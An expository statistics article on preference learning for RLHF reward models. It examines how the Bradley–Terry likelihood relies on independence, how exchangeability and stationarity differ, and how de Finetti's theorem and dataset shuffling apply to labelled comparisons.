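# Exchangeability and Independence in Learning from Preference Comparisons

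## Preference comparisons and three sampling assumptions

Preference learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that infers what people value from their choices between alternatives. Its most prominent application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a language model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. The developer shows people a prompt with two candidate responses and records which one they prefer. The developer then uses these records to fit a *reward model*, a function that scores any response to any prompt, and trains the language model to write responses that score well.

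A *comparison* consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the field for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The label marks the second answer as preferred.

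Most theorems about reward models assume that comparisons are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from one fixed distribution. This assumption is doubtful in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that labels are judgments people make under particular instructions, in a particular culture and often under time pressure, and people who work on the same project share many of those circumstances. Some of the theorems still hold under weaker assumptions, chiefly exchangeability and stationarity, but others do not.

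### The Bradley–Terry model and its likelihood

Write $X_i$ for the prompt $x_i$ and the two responses $(a_i, b_i)$ in the $i$-th comparison. Let the label $Y_i$ equal 1 if the person preferred $a_i$ and 0 if the person preferred $b_i$, and write $Z_i = (X_i, Y_i)$ for the whole record. A reward function $r$ gives each response a number, and the *reward gap* is the difference

$$\Delta_r(X_i) = r(x_i, a_i) - r(x_i, b_i).$$

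The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the gap into a probability. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, starts from its original form. Each item has a positive strength, and a judge picks item 1 over item 2 with probability $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Setting each strength to $e^{r}$ and dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives

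$$P(Y_i = 1 \mid X_i) = \frac{e^{r(x_i,a_i)}}{e^{r(x_i,a_i)} + e^{r(x_i,b_i)}} = \sigma(\Delta_r(X_i)), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A gap of 0 gives each response a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The model therefore predicts that people will sometimes disagree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves every gap unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward, however many labels are collected.

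In practice, the function $r$ is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number instead of a next word. If only that layer is trained, and the rest of the network stays fixed and supplies the features $\phi(x,a)$, the reward is linear, $r(x,a) = \eta^\top \phi(x,a)$. Fitting it is then ordinary logistic regression on differences of features, as Liu and colleagues point out. This linear case is the best understood theoretically.

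Developers fit $r$ by maximum likelihood: they choose the reward function under which the labels they observed were most probable. To do so they need the joint probability of all $n$ labels given all $n$ pairs. The chain rule of probability always allows the factorization

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid X_1, \dots, X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, X_1, \dots, X_n),$$

which assumes nothing and, on its own, helps nobody, because each factor may depend on every earlier label. Independence enters when one replaces each factor by $P(y_i \mid X_i)$. The replacement asserts that, once you know the prompt and the two responses, the other labels and the other pairs tell you nothing more about this label. A further step puts the same function $r$ into every factor. With $s_i = 1$ when $y_i = 1$ and $s_i = -1$ otherwise, the product becomes

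$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(s_i\,\Delta_r(X_i)).$$

Using one $r$ throughout amounts to assuming what Liu and colleagues call homogeneous feedback, where all annotators share the same preference mechanism. Taking logarithms, averaging and changing the sign yields the training loss that appears in nearly every RLHF codebase:

$$L_n(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma(s_i\,\Delta_r(X_i)).$$

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of a single label. It doesn't specify the joint probability of two labels, so independence between them is a separate assumption. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is unusual in stating this assumption explicitly. It lists the Bradley–Terry assumptions as transitivity, a scalar reward, and independence across pairs, which it glosses as "no annotator effects". It adds that these assumptions are often violated in practice.

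How much a violation matters depends on what the fit is used for. Suppose a clerical error enters every record twice. The second copy of a label is certain given the first, so the true probability of the dataset equals that of the original records, but the product above squares it. Squaring a positive function does not move its maximum, so the fitted reward model is unchanged. However, the textbook formula for its standard error now uses $2n$ comparisons when there are only $n$, so the result is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

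### Kinds of guarantee

Theorems about reward models give several kinds of guarantee. Consistency means that the fitted reward gaps, or the parameters behind them, converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons $n$ grows without limit. For a finite dataset, a bound on parameter error gives an explicit limit on the distance between the fitted and true parameters. This limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ and shrinks as $n$ grows. A generalization bound limits how far the expected loss on new comparisons can exceed the loss on the training comparisons. A confidence interval is a range, computed from the data, that contains the true value of a quantity such as a reward gap in a stated share of repeated datasets. Under a coverage guarantee, the set of labels predicted for the next observation contains the actual label with at least a stated probability.

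Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work through several of these under i.i.d. sampling. They show that if the model class contains the true preference probabilities, any reward function that minimizes the expected loss reproduces those probabilities on almost every pair the data source compares. This is the step on which a proof of consistency rests. They then bound the average squared error in the reward gaps by an expression of the form

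$$\frac{C}{\lambda}\left( \text{complexity of the model class} + M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}} \right),$$

where $C$ and $M$ are constants and $\lambda$, which they call connectivity, measures how well the compared pairs cover the responses on which one later wants to use the reward model. The $\sqrt{1/n}$ is where the sampling assumption does its work, since it reflects how fast an average of $n$ independent terms settles down. For confidence intervals the usual route runs through asymptotic normality. Liu and colleagues state the generic result for the linear reward as

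$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\eta - \eta^\star) \to N(0, \Sigma^\star),$$

with $\hat\eta$ the fitted parameters, $\eta^\star$ the true ones and $\Sigma^\star$ a covariance matrix that the analyst must estimate. If the formula for $\Sigma^\star$ supposes independence and the labels are positively correlated, the interval will generally be too narrow, as it was for the duplicated records.

### Three properties and their order

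We can treat the dataset as the first $n$ terms of an infinite sequence $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$, where the later terms are the comparisons the developer would get by continuing to pay for labels.

The sequence is **i.i.d.** if there is one distribution $Q$ such that, for every $n$ and all sets $A_1, \dots, A_n$ of possible comparisons,

$$P(Z_1 \in A_1, \dots, Z_n \in A_n) = Q(A_1) \times \cdots \times Q(A_n).$$

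Knowing any of the comparisons then tells you nothing about the rest.

The sequence is **exchangeable** if, for every $n$ and every permutation $\pi$ of the numbers $1, \dots, n$,

$$(Z_{\pi(1)}, \dots, Z_{\pi(n)}) \ \text{has the same joint distribution as}\ (Z_1, \dots, Z_n).$$

The order of the records carries no information. Knowing the result of comparison 7 may help a lot in predicting comparison 8, but no more than it helps in predicting comparison 8,000.

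The sequence is **stationary** if, for every $n$ and every shift $k$,

$$(Z_{1+k}, \dots, Z_{n+k}) \ \text{has the same joint distribution as}\ (Z_1, \dots, Z_n).$$

Under stationarity, a run of fifty consecutive comparisons has the same joint distribution whether it starts in January or in June. Order within the run may still matter, since neighbouring comparisons can resemble each other more than distant ones.

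Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable. Its joint probability is a product of $n$ factors that all use the same $Q$, so reordering the records only reorders the factors and leaves the product unchanged.

Every infinite exchangeable sequence is stationary. Fix $n$ and $k$, and take the permutation of $1, \dots, n+k$ that moves the last $n$ positions to the front:

$$\pi(i) = i + k \ \text{ for } i \le n, \qquad \pi(i) = i - n \ \text{ for } i > n.$$

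By exchangeability, the reordered list $(Z_{1+k}, \dots, Z_{n+k}, Z_1, \dots, Z_k)$ has the same joint distribution as $(Z_1, \dots, Z_{n+k})$. The first $n$ entries of the two lists therefore have the same joint distribution. These entries are $(Z_{1+k}, \dots, Z_{n+k})$ and $(Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$, so the sequence is stationary.

### Label sequences that separate them

The converse of each implication is false, and labelling projects provide counterexamples. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that every comparison pairs a long response with a short one, and that the prompts and responses are independent draws from one source. Let $Y_i = 1$ when the annotator prefers the long response.

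*Exchangeable without independence.* One wave of annotators labels the whole dataset under shared instructions that the analyst has never seen. The instructions either reward thoroughness, in which case each annotator picks the long response with probability 0.7, or reward brevity, in which case the probability is 0.3. The analyst considers the two equally likely. A sequence of $n$ labels with $m$ ones then has probability

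$$\tfrac12\, (0.7)^m (0.3)^{n-m} + \tfrac12\, (0.3)^m (0.7)^{n-m},$$

which depends on how many ones there are and not on where they stand, so the sequence is exchangeable. It is not independent. The first label favours the long response with probability 0.5, but once it has done so, the second follows with probability 0.58, because the first label is evidence about the instructions. Anyone who had read them would regard the very same labels as independent, and de Finetti's theorem extends this picture to every infinite exchangeable sequence.

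The ignorance in this example is realistic. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a critical survey of how developers collect and document alignment data, finds that OpenAI's account of GPT-4 does not mention how the developers ranked their objectives when these conflicted. OpenAI did publish its ranking for InstructGPT, which changed between phases. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that labelers put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Collecting data in waves is also ordinary practice. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), OpenAI sent instructions to its contractors over Slack and collected data in three rounds, each with a separate web interface that was revised several times.

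*Stationary without exchangeability.* Now suppose the workforce has a mood, patient or hurried, that follows a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one. Between one comparison and the next the mood persists with probability 0.9 and flips with probability 0.1. Patient annotators pick the long response with probability 0.7 and hurried ones with probability 0.3. If each mood is equally likely at the start, it stays equally likely at every later moment, and the sequence is stationary. The chance that two neighbouring labels both favour the long response is

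$$0.45 \times 0.49 + 0.45 \times 0.09 + 0.10 \times 0.21 = 0.282,$$

where the three terms cover both labels under patience, both under hurry, and a change of mood in between. For labels two steps apart the same calculation gives about 0.276. Swapping the second and third records would therefore change the joint distribution, which exchangeability forbids.

*Independent, but neither exchangeable nor stationary.* A developer recruits a new annotator for every comparison over a year in which the probability that an annotator prefers the longer response rises on a fixed schedule from 0.3 to 0.7. Nothing but the date links one annotator's choice to another's, so the labels are independent. But they are neither exchangeable nor stationary, because both properties require every comparison to have the same distribution, and the distribution in December differs from the one in January. The labels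 are independent only because the schedule is fixed. If it were random, early labels would be evidence about it and therefore about later labels.

The covariance between two labels, which is zero when they are independent, shows how the examples differ:

| Source of the labels | Chance of favouring the long response | Covariance, 1 step apart | 2 steps apart | 10 steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
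| One wave, unknown instructions | 0.5 throughout | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Workforce with a changing mood | 0.5 throughout | 0.032 | 0.026 | 0.004 |
| Taste on a fixed upward schedule | rises from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

About half the labels favour the long response in the long run when the mood wanders, and over the full year when taste climbs. Under the unknown instructions, the share settles at either 0.7 or 0.3, and buying more labels from the same wave doesn't show the developer what the share would be under the other set of instructions. More data therefore cannot average away this dependence, even though it looks the mildest of the three because it doesn't involve the order of the labels.

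Every exchangeable sequence is stationary, but independence neither implies nor follows from either property. An independent sequence that is also exchangeable or stationary is i.i.d., because all its terms share one distribution.

Shuffling a finite list of comparisons uniformly at random makes it exchangeable, whatever process produced it, because every order of the records becomes equally likely. Shuffling does not make the records independent, and it does not make them exchangeable with comparisons collected later, which were not part of the shuffle.

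### Independent pairs and independent labels

A comparison has two random parts, and "independent comparisons" bundles a claim about each. The joint probability of a dataset always splits as

$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n) \times P(Y_1, \dots, Y_n \mid X_1, \dots, X_n).$$

The pairs are independent when the first factor is a product of terms $P(X_i)$, so knowing the prompt and responses in one record doesn't help predict those in another. The labels are independent given the pairs when the second factor is a product of terms $P(Y_i \mid X_i)$. A dataset is i.i.d. if both conditions hold, all pairs come from the same distribution, and the conditional distribution of the label given the pair is the same for every record.

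The likelihood uses only the claim about labels. When the first factor does not involve the reward function, it is a constant as far as the maximization goes and drops out. The pairs may repeat or cluster, or follow a list that someone wrote by hand, without spoiling the product of Bradley–Terry terms. (Choosing each new pair in the light of earlier labels is more delicate, because the later pairs then carry information about the earlier labels.)

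Pairs often depend on each other. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, OpenAI generally gave 5% of tasks to ten labelers each to measure their agreement. The ten records of one task have identical pairs, but their labels may still be independent given the pair if the ten people judged separately and by the same standard. Prompts also cluster by user. The InstructGPT dataset allowed up to 200 prompts from a single user, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes splitting the training, validation and test data by user so that no user's prompts appeared in more than one set.

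In the opposite failure, the prompts are independent but the labels are dependent. This happens with the unknown instructions above, and also whenever annotators rank several responses at once. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and the developers converted each ranking into comparisons of every pair, which gives 36 comparisons for nine responses. If the three pairwise labels for three responses of equal reward were independent, they would form a cycle ($a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, $c$ beats $a$, or the reverse) a quarter of the time, but a ranking never produces a cycle. Nine responses without ties have 362,880 possible rankings, while 36 unconstrained labels could form roughly 69 billion patterns.

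The InstructGPT developers found that comparisons within one labelling task were "very correlated", so shuffling them all into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass. When they instead treated all comparisons from one prompt as a single training item, accuracy on validation data improved. As Lambert explains, averaging the loss within each prompt also stops prompts with many responses from dominating the total. The developers' experience is good evidence that dependence matters in real preference data, but it does not show which dependence caused the overfitting. The shuffled comparisons shared prompts and response texts, so the model took up to eight gradient steps on the same response within one pass. That repetition alone could cause overfitting, even if the labels had been independent given the pairs. The new batching removed the repeated updates but could not make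 labels from one ranking independent.

The distribution of pairs matters when the question is about new comparisons rather than the observed labels. Pukdee and colleagues show that the expected Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the mismatch between true and modelled preference probabilities. They measure mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The weights reflect how often the data source compares each pair, while the true probabilities describe how people choose within a pair. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the best fit matches the true probabilities on every pair with positive weight, whatever the weights are. If the model is wrong, the weights determine how the best fit trades errors on some pairs against errors on others.

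If ten thousand people separately judge the same pair of responses, their labels can be independent, but the comparisons cover only that pair. The reward model will learn the reward gap between those two responses very precisely and nothing about any other response. In the error bound above, $\lambda$ falls to zero and the bound becomes infinite. Pukdee and colleagues tested less extreme cases with synthetic data on 16 items, holding the true reward function fixed and varying how the rejected responses were generated. When the rejected responses were overwhelmingly poor or overwhelmingly good, both connectivity and the accuracy of the learned reward dropped.

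Their test on real data supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. They fitted a linear reward model to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and scored all four models on one test set, drawn from UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets. Accuracy ranged from 74.0% for the model trained on HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, to 82.2% for the one trained on UltraFeedback. The training sets differ in who or what produced the labels as well as in which pairs they contain, so we can't attribute the gap to the pairs alone.

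That paper's condition of "positive–negative conditional independence" requires the winner and the loser within a single comparison to arise independently given the prompt. It is easily confused with independence between comparisons, but a dataset can satisfy it even when its comparisons depend heavily on one another. A dataset can also violate it when its comparisons are i.i.d., for example if a writer produces the better response in each comparison by editing the worse one.

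Liu and colleagues argue that inference for reward models should account for the dependence that data collection creates, and they consider methods that stay valid under adaptive collection, uneven prompts and heterogeneous annotators largely undeveloped. They are concerned with confidence intervals and tests. Other guarantees may need weaker assumptions, as the duplicated records suggest, or different ones, as the ten thousand labels of one pair suggest. Comparisons are almost never i.i.d., so to judge whether a dataset is good enough, one has to check which assumption the proof of each guarantee uses.

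## De Finetti's theorem and the latent population state

By de Finetti's theorem, the terms of every infinite exchangeable sequence are i.i.d. given some unobserved quantity, just as labels collected under unknown instructions are i.i.d. given those instructions. Bruno de Finetti proved the binary case around 1930. In *La prévision* (1937) he presented the theorem and the philosophy of probability behind it.

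### The theorem for labels and for comparisons

Suppose that the labels $Y_1, Y_2, \dots$ form an infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones. Then there is exactly one probability distribution $\mu$ on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for every $n$ and every list of labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$ with $m$ ones,

$$P(Y_1 = y_1, \dots, Y_n = y_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^m (1-\theta)^{n-m}\, \mu(d\theta).$$

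The expression inside the integral is the probability of the list if the labels are independent and each equals 1 with probability $\theta$. The integral averages this probability over the possible values of $\theta$, weighted by the *mixing measure* $\mu$. In the example of the unknown instructions, $\mu$ puts weight ½ on $\theta = 0.7$ and ½ on $\theta = 0.3$, so the integral is a sum of two terms.

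A comparison also contains a prompt and two responses, so a reward learner needs a more general version. Hewitt and Savage (1955), in *Symmetric measures on Cartesian products*, extended the theorem well beyond binary variables. In the form that Pestov (2010) gives in *Predictive PAC learnability*, a paper on learning from exchangeable data, the sequence $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$ is exchangeable if and only if

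$$P(Z_1 \in A_1, \dots, Z_n \in A_n) = \int Q(A_1) \times \cdots \times Q(A_n)\; \mu(dQ)$$

for every $n$ and all sets $A_1, \dots, A_n$ of possible comparisons. The average now runs over probability distributions $Q$ on whole records. Each $Q$ is a *latent population state*. It specifies how often the source yields each prompt and pair of responses, and how often people prefer each response. *Exchangeable Random Sequences*, an online notebook page, turns the formula into a recipe for generating data: choose $Q$ at random once, then keep drawing every record independently from that same $Q$. The $Q$ that actually produced a dataset is its *realized state*.

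At one extreme, $\mu$ puts all its weight on a single $Q$, and the comparisons are i.i.d. Pestov describes the opposite extreme, a sequence of identical copies of one random record. This sequence is exchangeable, and each possible state allows only one record, so every term after the first is redundant.

The theorem requires technical conditions on the values the records can take. Alam (2020), in *Generalizing the de Finetti–Hewitt–Savage Theorem*, reviews the known cases and extends the theorem to any Hausdorff space, a very broad class, provided the records' common distribution satisfies a regularity condition. Comparisons of text meet these conditions because there are only countably many finite strings of characters.

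A state fixes both the distribution of the pairs and the probability of each label given its pair. If states differ only in their pairs, for example because one month's users mostly ask about code and another month's about cooking, the usual likelihood remains correct, since it requires only that the labels be independent given the pairs. If states differ in how people choose within a pair, the fitted reward depends on the state. The theorem implies that comparisons are independent given the state, but it does not restrict the preference probabilities, so choices within a state need not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

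### Why the theorem holds

For binary labels the argument has two steps, and it begins by showing that the share of ones settles down. Let $S_n$ be the number of ones among the first $n$ labels, $v$ the variance of a label, and $c$ the covariance between two labels. By exchangeability, $c$ is the same for every two labels. Expanding the square gives, for $n < N$,

$$E\left[\left(\frac{S_n}{n} - \frac{S_N}{N}\right)^2\right] = (v - c)\left(\frac1n - \frac1N\right).$$

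The right side stays below $(v-c)/n$ however large $N$ becomes. Shares computed from long stretches of the sequence are therefore close to one another, so they converge to a limit $\theta$. Rerunning the whole sequence from the start can give a different limit, and $\mu$ is the probability distribution of $\theta$.

The other step is to show that, given the share, order carries no information. Suppose exactly $M$ of the first $N$ labels are ones. Exchangeability makes every arrangement of these ones equally likely, so the first few labels behave like balls that someone draws without replacement from an urn with $M$ red balls and $N - M$ white ones. The chance that the first two are both red is

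$$\frac{M(M-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

With a share of 0.7, this probability is 0.467 for $N = 10$ and 0.4898 for $N = 1{,}000$, and it tends to $0.7^2 = 0.49$ as $N$ grows. Removing a ball from a large urn hardly changes what remains, so in the limit the draws are independent, each with success probability $\theta$. Averaging over $\theta$ then gives the integral.

*De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (2025) shows how fast the effect of the finite urn disappears as the number of records, $N$, grows. If $k$ records are drawn with replacement and none comes up twice, the result has the same distribution as a draw without replacement. The chance of a repeat is at most $k(k-1)/(2N)$, or 0.000045 for ten records out of a million. The argument doesn't depend on what the records contain, so it covers whole comparisons as well as binary labels.

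Deleting the first thousand labels does not change the long-run share. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *De Finetti theorem* states the general result as the Hewitt–Savage lemma: the information in a sequence that is unchanged by reordering any finite number of terms is the same as the information that is unchanged by removing any finite number of terms. A developer could therefore learn the state of an endless labelling wave from its later labels alone.

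### One pair of responses and two population states

Consider one prompt with two responses, A and B, which many annotators judge separately. A developer has written two instruction sheets. Under the first, each annotator prefers A with probability 0.7, and under the second with probability 0.4. A coin toss decides which sheet the whole workforce receives, and the analyst doesn't know how it fell. Let $Y_i = 1$ if annotator $i$ prefers A. The chance that a single label favours A is

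$$\tfrac12 (0.7) + \tfrac12 (0.4) = 0.55,$$

and the chance that the first two labels both favour A is

$$\tfrac12 (0.7)^2 + \tfrac12 (0.4)^2 = 0.325.$$

If the labels were independent, the second figure would be $0.55^2 = 0.3025$. The difference, 0.0225, is the covariance between two labels. It is also the variance of $\theta$, which lies 0.15 above or below its mean, and the same identity holds for every mixture:

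$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2) = E[\theta^2] - (E[\theta])^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

One label has variance $0.55 \times 0.45 = 0.2475$, so the correlation between any two labels is $0.0225 / 0.2475 = 1/11$, or about 0.09.

A correlation of 0.09 looks harmless, but it has a large effect on the fitted reward. With a single pair in the data, the training loss depends only on the reward gap $\Delta$ between A and B. If A wins $m$ of the $n$ comparisons, the loss is

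$$L_n(\Delta) = -\frac{m}{n} \log \sigma(\Delta) - \left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right) \log \sigma(-\Delta).$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(\Delta) - m/n$, so at the minimum the predicted probability equals the observed share, which gives $\hat\Delta = \log\big(m/(n-m)\big)$. Pestov states a strong law of large numbers for exchangeable sequences, under which averages converge to their expected values in the realized state. The share $m/n$ therefore tends to 0.7 or 0.4, not to 0.55. The fitted gap tends to $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx +0.85$ under the first sheet and to $\log(0.4/0.6) \approx -0.41$ under the second. A language model that learns from this reward will favour A in the first case and B in the second.

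Suppose instead that the developer tosses a separate coin for every annotator, and that each annotator labels once. The two sheets influence people as before, but each label now has its own independently drawn state, so knowing one label no longer helps predict another. The labels are i.i.d. with probability 0.55, and the fitted gap tends to $\log(0.55/0.45) \approx +0.20$.

| | One shared state | A fresh state for every label |
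|---|---|---|
| Chance that one label favours A | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Chance that two labels both favour A | 0.325 | 0.3025 |
| Correlation between two labels | 0.09 | 0 |
| Typical number of wins for A in 1,000 labels | about 700 or about 400 | about 550 |
| Limit of the fitted reward gap | +0.85 or −0.41 | +0.20 |

The limit of +0.20 is slightly below +0.22, the average of the other two limits, because pooling the labels averages probabilities rather than log-odds.

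When all 1,000 labels share one state, the number of wins has a standard deviation of about 15 around that state's mean, which is either 700 or 400, so a count of 550 would be about ten standard deviations from both. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) notes that an average of exchangeable data need not concentrate around the mean of a single term. It cites a theorem of Gottschling and Caprio that gives a weaker guarantee, which is that the average is likely to be near the interval between the lowest and highest means the states allow. Here that interval runs from 0.4 to 0.7, so it includes 0.55, even though large datasets from a shared state almost never have an average near that value.

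The correlation of 0.09 also cannot be detected from one file. Given the first sheet, the labels are i.i.d., so the file looks like any other i.i.d. file in which A wins 70% of the time. A test for a shared state therefore needs more than one wave of labels.

### Datasets that cannot grow forever

In the proof, $N$ grows without limit. If the sequence is finite, the urn stays finite too, and the representation can fail. *Quantum de Finetti theorems for states and channels in any distance measure* (2026) repeats a counterexample by the statistician Persi Diaconis, in which two labels are $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$, each with probability ½. A developer would get such labels by asking two annotators to defend opposite sides and tossing a coin to decide who defends A. The labels are exchangeable because swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. In any mixture, however, both labels would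 equal 1 with probability $E[\theta^2]$, which is at least $(E[\theta])^2 = ¼$, whereas here that probability is zero. Nor can these two labels be part of an exchangeable set of three, because every pair would then have to disagree, and among three binary labels at least two must agree.

*Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (2025) points out that the formula also holds for finite sequences if negative weights are allowed. For the two opposed annotators, weights of −½ on $\theta = 0$, 2 on $\theta = ½$ and −½ on $\theta = 1$ reproduce the joint distribution exactly. But a weight of −½ cannot be the probability that a population is in some state, so this version of the formula no longer describes a latent state in any useful sense.

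Sampling without replacement causes the same problem in a milder form. Suppose a project has 40 annotators with fixed opinions, and each labels the pair once, in random order. Every vote for A leaves fewer supporters of A among those still to vote. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* gives the covariance between two such draws as $-\sigma^2/(N-1)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance within the finite population of size $N$. With 40 annotators the correlation is −1/39. A mixture can't reproduce this, because its covariance is the variance of $\theta$, which is never negative. If the 40 annotators are a sample from a large pool that the developer could keep hiring from, the labels belong to a long exchangeable sequence and the representation can be used again.

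For a dataset that is part of a longer exchangeable sequence, Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, proved an approximate version of the theorem. They compared the distribution of the first $k$ terms of an exchangeable sequence of length $n$ with the closest mixture of i.i.d. distributions. As a measure of distance, take the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. (Some authors use twice this number, so published bounds can differ by a factor of two.) The distance is at most

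$$\frac{2ck}{n} \ \text{ if each term has } c \text{ possible values,} \qquad \text{and at most} \quad \frac{k(k-1)}{n} \ \text{ in general.}$$

Diaconis and Freedman also gave examples showing that these rates, $k/n$ and $k(k-1)/n$, cannot be improved.

For labels alone, $c = 2$. If 1,000 labels are the start of an exchangeable sequence of a million, their distribution lies within 0.004 of a mixture. For whole comparisons, $c$ counts every possible prompt with every possible pair of responses, so the first bound is too large to be useful. Under the general bound, 1,000 comparisons must be the start of an exchangeable sequence of about 100 million to guarantee that their distribution lies within 0.01 of a mixture. The assumption is that the process could continue that far with the order of the records still carrying no information; the additional records need not be collected.

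De Finetti's theorem concerns infinite sequences, and real data are always finite. *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* argues that the theorem still applies to finite stretches of a potentially infinite stream, as long as every initial stretch is exchangeable, but fails for a closed batch of fixed length. A preference dataset is a stretch of a stream if the developer keeps buying labels in the same way, and a closed batch if the project ends and no more labels will be collected.

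### What shuffling does to a file

Developers routinely shuffle a dataset before training or setting aside a test set. Shuffling makes the rows exchangeable and matches the urn in the proof exactly, with the rows as the balls.

*Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025), which studies algorithms that receive data in random order, uses the results of Diaconis and Freedman to describe how far draws from such an urn depart from independence. For an urn with balls of two colours, the distance between sampling with and without replacement grows roughly in proportion to the fraction of the urn sampled. A hundred labels from a shuffled file of 100,000 therefore behave almost like independent draws. The difference is substantial for half the file and extreme for the whole file, since the file's total and all the other labels determine the last one.

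These nearly independent draws come from the file's own distribution. *Quantum de Finetti theorems for states and channels in any distance measure* explains that, in the finite version of the theorem, the natural mixing measure is the distribution of the sequence's empirical measure, the list of how often each value occurs. When a file is shuffled, its composition takes the place of the latent population state. A small random batch therefore gives good information about the file, but how well the file represents people outside it depends on how the developer collected the data.

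Suppose the developer shuffles the labels from the year in which taste for longer responses rose steadily, and holds out a tenth of them. About half the training labels favour the long response, so the fitted gap is about zero and the predicted probability is about 0.5. The held-out labels match this prediction because they come from the same shuffled set. But if tastes then stay at their December level, annotators the following January will prefer the long response 70% of the time, so the test result is misleading about later preferences.

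Shuffling would have protected the developer only if the future comparisons had been included in the shuffle. A developer can arrange this for prompts by collecting a long list, shuffling it, and labelling the first part now and the rest later. The two sets of prompts are then exchangeable with each other, but the labels are exchangeable only if the annotators' behaviour does not change between the two sessions.

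Shuffling also does not make a dataset more informative. The number of wins for A is the same in every order, so its precision as an estimate cannot change. In the example of the wandering mood, the covariance was 0.032 between neighbouring labels and fell with distance. In a shuffled file of 1,000 such labels, any two rows have a covariance of about 0.0003, but there are nearly half a million pairs, and their covariances add up to the same total as before. Under a shared state, every pair of labels already has the same covariance, so shuffling has no effect. A developer who discards the original order can no longer notice a trend, so it makes sense to keep the timestamps.

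### What the latent state represents

The theorem identifies a state with a distribution $Q$ but does not specify what causes that distribution. A 70% preference for A could result from an instruction sheet, a recruitment agency or a change to the labelling interface's design. It could also describe two different populations. In one, every annotator chooses A with probability 0.7, while in the other, seven annotators in ten always choose A and three always choose B. If each person labels only once and the developer draws from a large pool, both populations produce the same $Q$.

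Conversely, a real cause need not appear as a latent state. When a separate coin toss decided which of the two instruction sheets each annotator received, the sheets influenced every label, yet the mixing measure put all its weight on 0.55. The latent state in the theorem is whatever remains uncertain about the sequence as a whole after individual fluctuations have averaged out.

Statisticians understand this quantity in two main ways. On the subjectivist reading, which was de Finetti's own, a probability is somebody's degree of belief, a view he summed up in the phrase "Probability does not exist". Exchangeability is then a judgment of symmetry. An analyst who knows nothing that distinguishes one record from another should consider every ordering equally probable. If the analyst extends that judgment to an infinite sequence, then to be consistent they must make the same predictions as someone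 who believes in a fixed unknown rate $\theta$ with prior distribution $\mu$. They don't have to believe that such a rate exists, because on this reading the state is a device for organizing predictions about labels.

Whether to judge the records exchangeable depends on what the analyst knows. Someone who sees the annotators' names will expect two labels from the same person to agree more often than labels from two different people, and so won't treat all the records as exchangeable. A colleague who receives the same file without the names can reasonably treat them as exchangeable, without disagreeing with the first analyst about any fact.

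Under this reading a reward learner can claim a prediction. Take the two states with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4, and suppose A wins seven of the first ten comparisons. The odds in favour of the first state rise by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.4}\right)^7 \left(\frac{0.3}{0.6}\right)^3 \approx 6.3,$$

which takes its probability from 0.50 to 0.86. The chance that the next annotator prefers A accordingly rises from 0.55 to 0.66. The learner can defend this figure without claiming that A has a true reward.

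However, the figure is reliable only if the mixing measure is. Suppose A then wins 550 of 1,000 comparisons. An analyst who considers only 0.7 and 0.4 possible will give 0.4 a probability of about 98%, because both values fit the data poorly but 0.4 fits slightly better. The analyst will then predict that the next annotator prefers A with probability 0.40, even though A won 55% of the comparisons. If $\mu$ had spread even a little weight over the whole interval, the prediction would have been close to 0.55. Subjectivists therefore have a practical reason to avoid mixing measures that rule values out in advance.

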